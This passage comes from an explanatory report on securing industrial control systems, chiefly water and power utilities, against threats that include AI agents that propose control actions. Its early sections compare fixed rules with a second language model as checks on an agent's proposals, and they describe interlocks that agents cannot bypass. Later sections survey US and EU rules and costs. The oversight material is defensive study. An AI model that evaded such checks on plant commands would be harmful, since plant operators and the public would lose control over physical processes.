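NAMUR's recommendation NE 178 describes how outside software can send requests to a control system. Pakala and Diedrich report that it favours accepting these requests automatically, without human involvement. This suits a factory that changes its settings many times a day, but saves very little for a water company that needs only one decision every evening.

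A second language model is a less reliable check on an AI component's actions than fixed rules. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated 20 fault scenarios in a chemical plant, 18 of which stopped the plant if no agent intervened. Four language models proposed corrective actions, and the paper compared several ways of checking the proposals. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 7 scenarios with fixed rules, 13 with no check and 15 with a language model as judge.

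The other three models did better, with 5 to 8 stops when a check was in place. The faults in these scenarios were accidental, so the results don't show how either kind of check would handle an attacker. In four scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling, no single permitted action could have kept the plant running. Independent safety functions stayed active throughout, and the agents could not bypass them.

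Human confirmation also takes time, which a daily schedule allows but a sudden fault may not. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), software tests an agent's proposals in a simulation and hands control to the safety system if it finds no safe plan within a set time.

### Does a return path undo one-way isolation?

A plant that sends data out through a diode but accepts proposed schedules over another channel no longer has a one-way connection. The enforcement point collects the schedules itself, so the cloud service cannot open a connection into the plant, but the plant's software still has to process outside data. A flaw in the program that reads the schedules could let an attacker take over the enforcement point and perhaps reach the SCADA server from there.

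How serious this is depends on what the channel can carry. A VPN connection can carry almost any traffic, whereas this channel carries 24 numbers, a serial number, a time, a hash and a signature, all in a fixed format. The program that reads them can therefore be small enough to test thoroughly, and the company can run that program on a separate computer that can pass on only a list of 24 numbers.

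A reply to the vendor such as "rejected, the maximum is 650" would also help an attacker find the limits. Under NE 178, the sender learns the status of its request but not how the plant works inside, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*.

Two alternatives avoid the return path. An operator could read the schedule on an office computer and type it into the SCADA system. Typing 24 numbers a day for one tank is tedious but manageable, but 50 tanks would need 1,200, and typing errors would become a problem. The company could also calculate the schedule on site. *Practical real-time optimization for energy efficient water distribution systems operation* presents a scheduling method that uses conventional optimisation based on a model of the network and is simple enough to run on the PLCs that most utilities already have in their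 pumping stations. A small company should probably try one of these alternatives before it builds a path from the cloud to its pumps.

### Published implementations

The closest published system is the work of Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*. They implemented NE 178 on a single industrial computer and connected it to a laboratory plant made of exchangeable modules. In their architecture, measurements leave through a one-way channel, and requests to change settings return through six steps:

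1. The system checks the sender's certificate, password and role.
2. It checks that the request is complete.
3. It translates the requested effect, such as a new motor speed, into particular settings. Outside software therefore never needs to know the plant's internal addresses, and the system rejects any kind of change that engineers have not defined.
4. It stores the request in a queue, which survives a power cut.
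5. It checks whether the plant is ready, for example whether the required staff are present.
6. It calculates the new values, checks them against their permitted ranges, and writes either all of them or none.

In eight laboratory tests, the system carried out a valid request to run a stirring motor at 700 revolutions per minute and correctly handled seven faulty cases, including an unknown user, an incomplete request and a value outside its range. These tests show that each step works as intended, but they provide little evidence of resistance to attack, since there was one test for each kind of fault and nobody tried to break in. People triggered the requests by hand because the connection to a cloud optimiser was not finished.

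Two details would need attention before a utility copied this system. Zhao and colleagues trust optimisation software installed on the computer itself, so it skips the first step. They reason that only the system's manager can install it, but an attacker could take it over later, and zero trust is meant to avoid such assumptions. One of the rejection messages also states that key personnel are not present. If the sender receives that message as written, someone with a stolen login could learn when the plant is unattended.

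The standards behind this approach are also still developing. A joint working group met in December 2025 to plan specifications and test strategies for 2026, according to ifak's *NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) Workshop in Mannheim*.

No utility appears to have published a trial of the whole arrangement, from signed model file to independent interlocks. The live runs of Joo and Kim come closest, but they took place at a test facility, without an operator confirming each change. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a commercial agent, launched in 2026, that continuously adjusts chemical dosing, pumping and aeration while operators keep manual control, but a product launch does not show how well the limits on such an agent work.

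Many water companies don't need a return path yet. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes facilities across the United States that use machine learning to inform operators' decisions, "not to automate operations". Those plants can adopt the one-way export, the separate identity and the model file check, and leave commands to their operators.

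## What do laws and standards require, and can small utilities comply?

Most of the advice described so far is voluntary. CISA presents the April 2026 zero-trust guide as help for owners, and a water company that ignores it breaks no law. IEC 62443 is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The main binding rules differ in whom they bind and what they demand:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Authentication or certificates | Zero trust | AI |
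|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP standards (US grid) | Grid owners and operators | Authenticated remote users; no device certificates | Permitted, not required | No specific rules |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act (US) | Water systems serving over 3,300 people | Not required | Not required | No specific rules |
| Pentagon zero-trust requirements (US) | Military owners of OT | Certificates for devices that support them | Required | Device identity rules that probably extend to AI services |
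| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium and large operators | Multi-factor login and cryptography where appropriate | Encouraged | No specific rules |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers | Protection against unauthorised access and altered commands, by any suitable method | Not required | Covers AI as part of a product |
| AI Act (EU) | Mainly AI suppliers | Not specified | Not required | Detailed rules for safety components |

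### The American grid

NERC's reliability standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards classify control systems as high, medium or low impact, based on how much their failure could harm the grid.

At high- and medium-impact sites, remote users must enter through an intermediate system, which is essentially a jump host. Multi-factor authentication is also required, as is encryption of the session as far as the intermediate system, according to Texas RE (2024), a regional body that checks compliance. Ferris's *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (2025) adds that utilities must be able to see and end active vendor sessions. These rules cover the login, but not the commands that continue from the intermediate system to an old controller. A separate standard, CIP-012, protects monitoring data sent between control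 centres.

The next version of the remote-access standard, CIP-005-8, allows for zero trust. Earlier versions assumed a perimeter around the network with controls at its entry points. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) explains that systems no longer have to "reside within" a perimeter but must be "protected by" one, and that this protection may consist of enforcement points close to each device. Utilities can keep their existing firewalls. The standard exempts relay messages that must trip a breaker within a few cycles, but not SCADA traffic, which is typically sent every two seconds or more and can tolerate the delay.

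CIP-005-8 is one of 11 revised standards that FERC approved in March 2026. The standards take effect on 1 July 2028, the first day of the first calendar quarter that starts at least 24 months after 26 May 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) describes this rule but gives the start date as 1 April 2028, which is less than 24 months after 26 May 2026.

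The package also contains a possible loophole. According to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), some duties that used to apply where "technically feasible" will apply "per system capability". FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) calls this exception "self-implementing" and acknowledges concerns about it. A utility that decides for itself what its old equipment can do has less reason to replace it.

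Utilities have had fewer duties at low-impact sites, although an attacker who hits many of these sites at once could do serious damage, as the Polish attacks on at least 30 small sites suggest. To reduce this risk, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) will require utilities to authenticate remote users at these sites, protect passwords in transit, and detect malicious traffic entering or leaving the site. The previous version of the standard required detection only for vendors' connections. FERC's description does not mention a second login factor, so a password may be enough. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but utilities follow a separate implementation plan.

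Two members of the public objected that detecting an intruder is of little use without a duty to respond. One also wanted minimum requirements for cryptography and network segmentation. FERC approved the standard unchanged, pointing out that these sites already need incident response plans and that NERC was working on better guidance.

CIP-015-1 requires utilities to monitor network traffic inside a site's perimeter, because monitoring only at the edge would miss an intruder who is already inside. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), the requirement takes effect at control centres on 1 October 2028. FERC approved a second version in August 2026. In 2029 it adds the systems that control digital and physical access to those centres, and in 2030 and 2031 it extends monitoring to other medium-impact sites. Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the industrial environments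 it assessed. Dragos sells such monitoring and its customers are not a random sample, but the long deadlines also suggest that most utilities are not yet close to ready.

None of these standards contains specific rules for AI. NERC told FERC that it would check its standards against new risks, including AI, as part of its long-term plan.

### American water systems

Federal rules for water are much weaker. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a utility that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its electronic systems, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA every five years that it has done both. The Act does not require any particular safeguard, so a utility can complete its assessment and still leave a controller on the public internet. Roughly four in five of the country's 50,000 or so community water systems are too small for the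 Act to apply.

The EPA tried to go further in March 2023 by telling states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, and two water associations joined them. A federal appeals court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Even the existing duties have proved hard to enforce. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating the Act.

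### The Pentagon's own control systems

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has the most explicit zero-trust requirements for OT. They apply to the department's own organisations and cover equipment such as the power and water systems on military bases, but they don't apply to a town's water company.

The Department of War published *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* in November 2025. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*, it contains 105 activities, 84 of which form the minimum "target" level. At that level, owners must list all accounts and devices, give users no more access than they need, and introduce multi-factor authentication or an approved alternative. They must also prevent unauthorised changes to controllers' configuration files.

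The certificate requirements are unusually concrete. Owners must issue certificates to every managed device in the operational layer, such as servers and operators' workstations, and to field controllers that support them. Controllers that do not support certificates need a documented exception or a retirement date. Owners must also prepare a break-glass procedure, with safeguards against misuse, that returns controllers to unprotected protocols if the mission requires it.

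The department departs from CISA's advice on one point. It wants a separate identity system for control networks, but plans to connect that system to its central login services over time. This would make accounts easier to manage, but could restore the link between office and control networks that CISA wants to cut.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) reports that military organisations must reach the target level of zero trust by the end of fiscal year 2030 (30 September 2030) and the advanced level by the end of fiscal 2033. The official responsible said that both dates could change in the new strategy, and *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) marks them as "notional". The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) had recommended a plan with milestones to speed up these policies. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems,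 operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that in December 2026 officials were still working to secure old hardware.

### Three European laws

The European Union divides the work between operators, manufacturers and AI suppliers.

The NIS2 Directive binds operators in sectors such as energy, drinking water and wastewater. It generally covers organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover, so many small water companies fall outside it. Operators must manage their risks, check their suppliers and report a serious incident within 24 hours. They must also have a policy on cryptography and use multi-factor or continuous authentication "where appropriate". Zero trust appears only in the directive's introductory text, as an example of good basic practice. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which countries had to pass by October 2024. Most missed the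 deadline, so an operator's duties depend on where it works.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, including PLCs and SCADA software. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings, control access, and protect data, commands and programs against unauthorised changes. Manufacturers can choose how to meet these requirements, and certificates are one option. They must also draw up a software bill of materials. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

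Secure defaults matter most for protections that owners seldom switch on themselves, such as the firmware check at the Polish wind and solar farms. But the effect will be slow because the product requirements do not apply to equipment already on the market unless someone substantially modifies it. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, or longer if they expect customers to keep using the product beyond that. Five years of updates should therefore not be enough for a controller with a 15-year working life.

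The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The AI system's supplier must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and protect the system against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. The operator has lighter duties, such as following the supplier's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

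These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Suppliers should confirm the date in the current official text.

It can be hard to tell which systems count as safety components. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An AI intrusion detector at the water company would therefore not be subject to the high-risk rules, even if its owner let it disconnect the pumping station automatically. A pump scheduler is a borderline case, because its purpose is to save electricity but the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. Independent float switches and fixed limits make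 such danger less likely, which strengthens the argument that the scheduler is not a safety component.

### What IEC 62443 certification shows

Buyers often ask for equipment with IEC 62443 certification, which has nothing to do with the digital certificates in PKI. Different parts of the series apply to different parties, so the first thing to check is which part an assessor used:

| Part | What an assessor examines | What it leaves open |
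|---|---|---|
| 4-1 | How a manufacturer develops and maintains its products | Whether a particular product has the features a plant needs |
| 4-2 | The security functions of a component, such as a PLC | Whether the owner has switched them on |
| 3-3 | The security functions of a complete control system | How the system is connected at a particular plant |
| 2-4 | The practices of an installer or maintenance company | Whether its staff followed them on a given job |

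The standards also define four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse (level 1) to protection against attackers with extensive resources and specialised skills (level 4). A product's level describes the protection it can provide when configured correctly. A plant built from level 3 controllers can still have poor security if the installer leaves a default password in place or connects the control network to the office network.

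Certification is still useful because it spares a small utility from testing a PLC itself, and a manufacturer with a good process is more likely to fix flaws found later. It does not cover whether an AI model makes good predictions, and a new firmware version may need a new assessment. The buyer should ask exactly which product version, part of the standard and level the certificate covers, then require the installer to show which security functions are active.

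### Costs and staff

FERC's order on low-impact sites applies to 1,673 grid organisations, of which FERC counts 406 as small. FERC estimates that each small organisation would spend about $19,000 on implementing the standard and $14,938 on paperwork (154 hours at $97 an hour) over three years, a total of $33,938. FERC does not break down the $19,000, which seems low for an owner that has to install detection equipment at several remote sites.

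Water utilities do not have to follow this standard, but the figures show why size matters. The same bill would cost a small water utility with 1,500 customer connections $33,938 ÷ 1,500 ÷ 3 years = $7.54 per connection per year. A city utility with 400,000 connections could spend ten times as much in total and pay only 28 cents per connection per year.

Continuous monitoring is far more expensive because someone has to respond to alarms at night. At FERC's hourly rate, keeping one person on duty around the clock costs 8,760 hours × $97 = $849,720 a year, or $566 per connection for a utility with 1,500 connections. A small utility clearly cannot provide this service alone. If 100 utilities of that size shared it, the cost would fall to $5.66 per connection, though the real saving would be smaller because one person could not handle simultaneous attacks on many of them.

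Tammer Haddad, one of the objectors to FERC's order, proposed regional security centres and a federal task force to develop shared services for small utilities. FERC declined to recommend the task force because it was outside the scope of the rule.

CISA already offers free network design reviews, training, and self-assessment software. The US Government Accountability Office's *Improvements Needed in Addressing Risks to Operational Technology* (2024) reports that 12 of 13 outside organisations described good experiences with CISA's OT products and services, although seven also described bad ones. The CISA service that helps owners find and remove intruders had only four employees and five contractors for OT, which CISA officials said was not enough to respond to significant attacks in several places at once. Attacks of this kind hit water utilities in a dozen states in July 2026.

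New programmes followed in 2026. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems, new research shows* (Sabin, 2026) mentions recent efforts by the White House, AI companies including Anthropic, and security organisations to lower costs and provide resources. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, launched a foundation for US utilities. It is too early to know how many small utilities will benefit. Free software or access to an AI model will help least where nobody has time to use it, so a useful measure of a programme is the hours of skilled work it provides at the plant.

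### Should governments impose security rules?

Agencies' voluntary guidance has warned against default passwords and exposed controllers for years, but attackers still used both in 2025 and 2026. A utility also has reason to spend less on security than the public would want, because some of the harm from a failure falls on others. Its customers lose their water, and an intruder may use its network to reach other networks.

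Companies sometimes support binding rules. In the electricity sector, six trade associations, including those of municipal and cooperative utilities, supported the new standard for low-impact sites. The industry helps write these standards, which probably makes them more workable. The American Water Works Association has backed a body to set standards for water in a similar way.

The main argument against unfunded mandates is that a small utility's customers would have to bear the cost alone. A small town may have to choose between paying for a monitoring service and repairing a leaking main. Mandates also require paperwork for auditors, which FERC estimates makes up 44% of a small organisation's compliance cost. The EPA found a high rate of violations, which suggests that a legal duty achieves little when utilities lack the staff to fulfil it.

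These objections are strong against rules that would make every small utility run its own PKI or monitor its network day and night, but weak against a ban on default passwords and on controllers that anyone on the internet can reach. Complying with such a ban costs little and an inspector can verify it in an afternoon, although a utility may still need a visiting engineer to trace what depends on an old password. Manufacturers should be responsible for building in signing and secure defaults because they can spread the cost over thousands of customers. If a government also wants round-the-clock monitoring at small sites, it should pay for a shared service before it sets a deadline.
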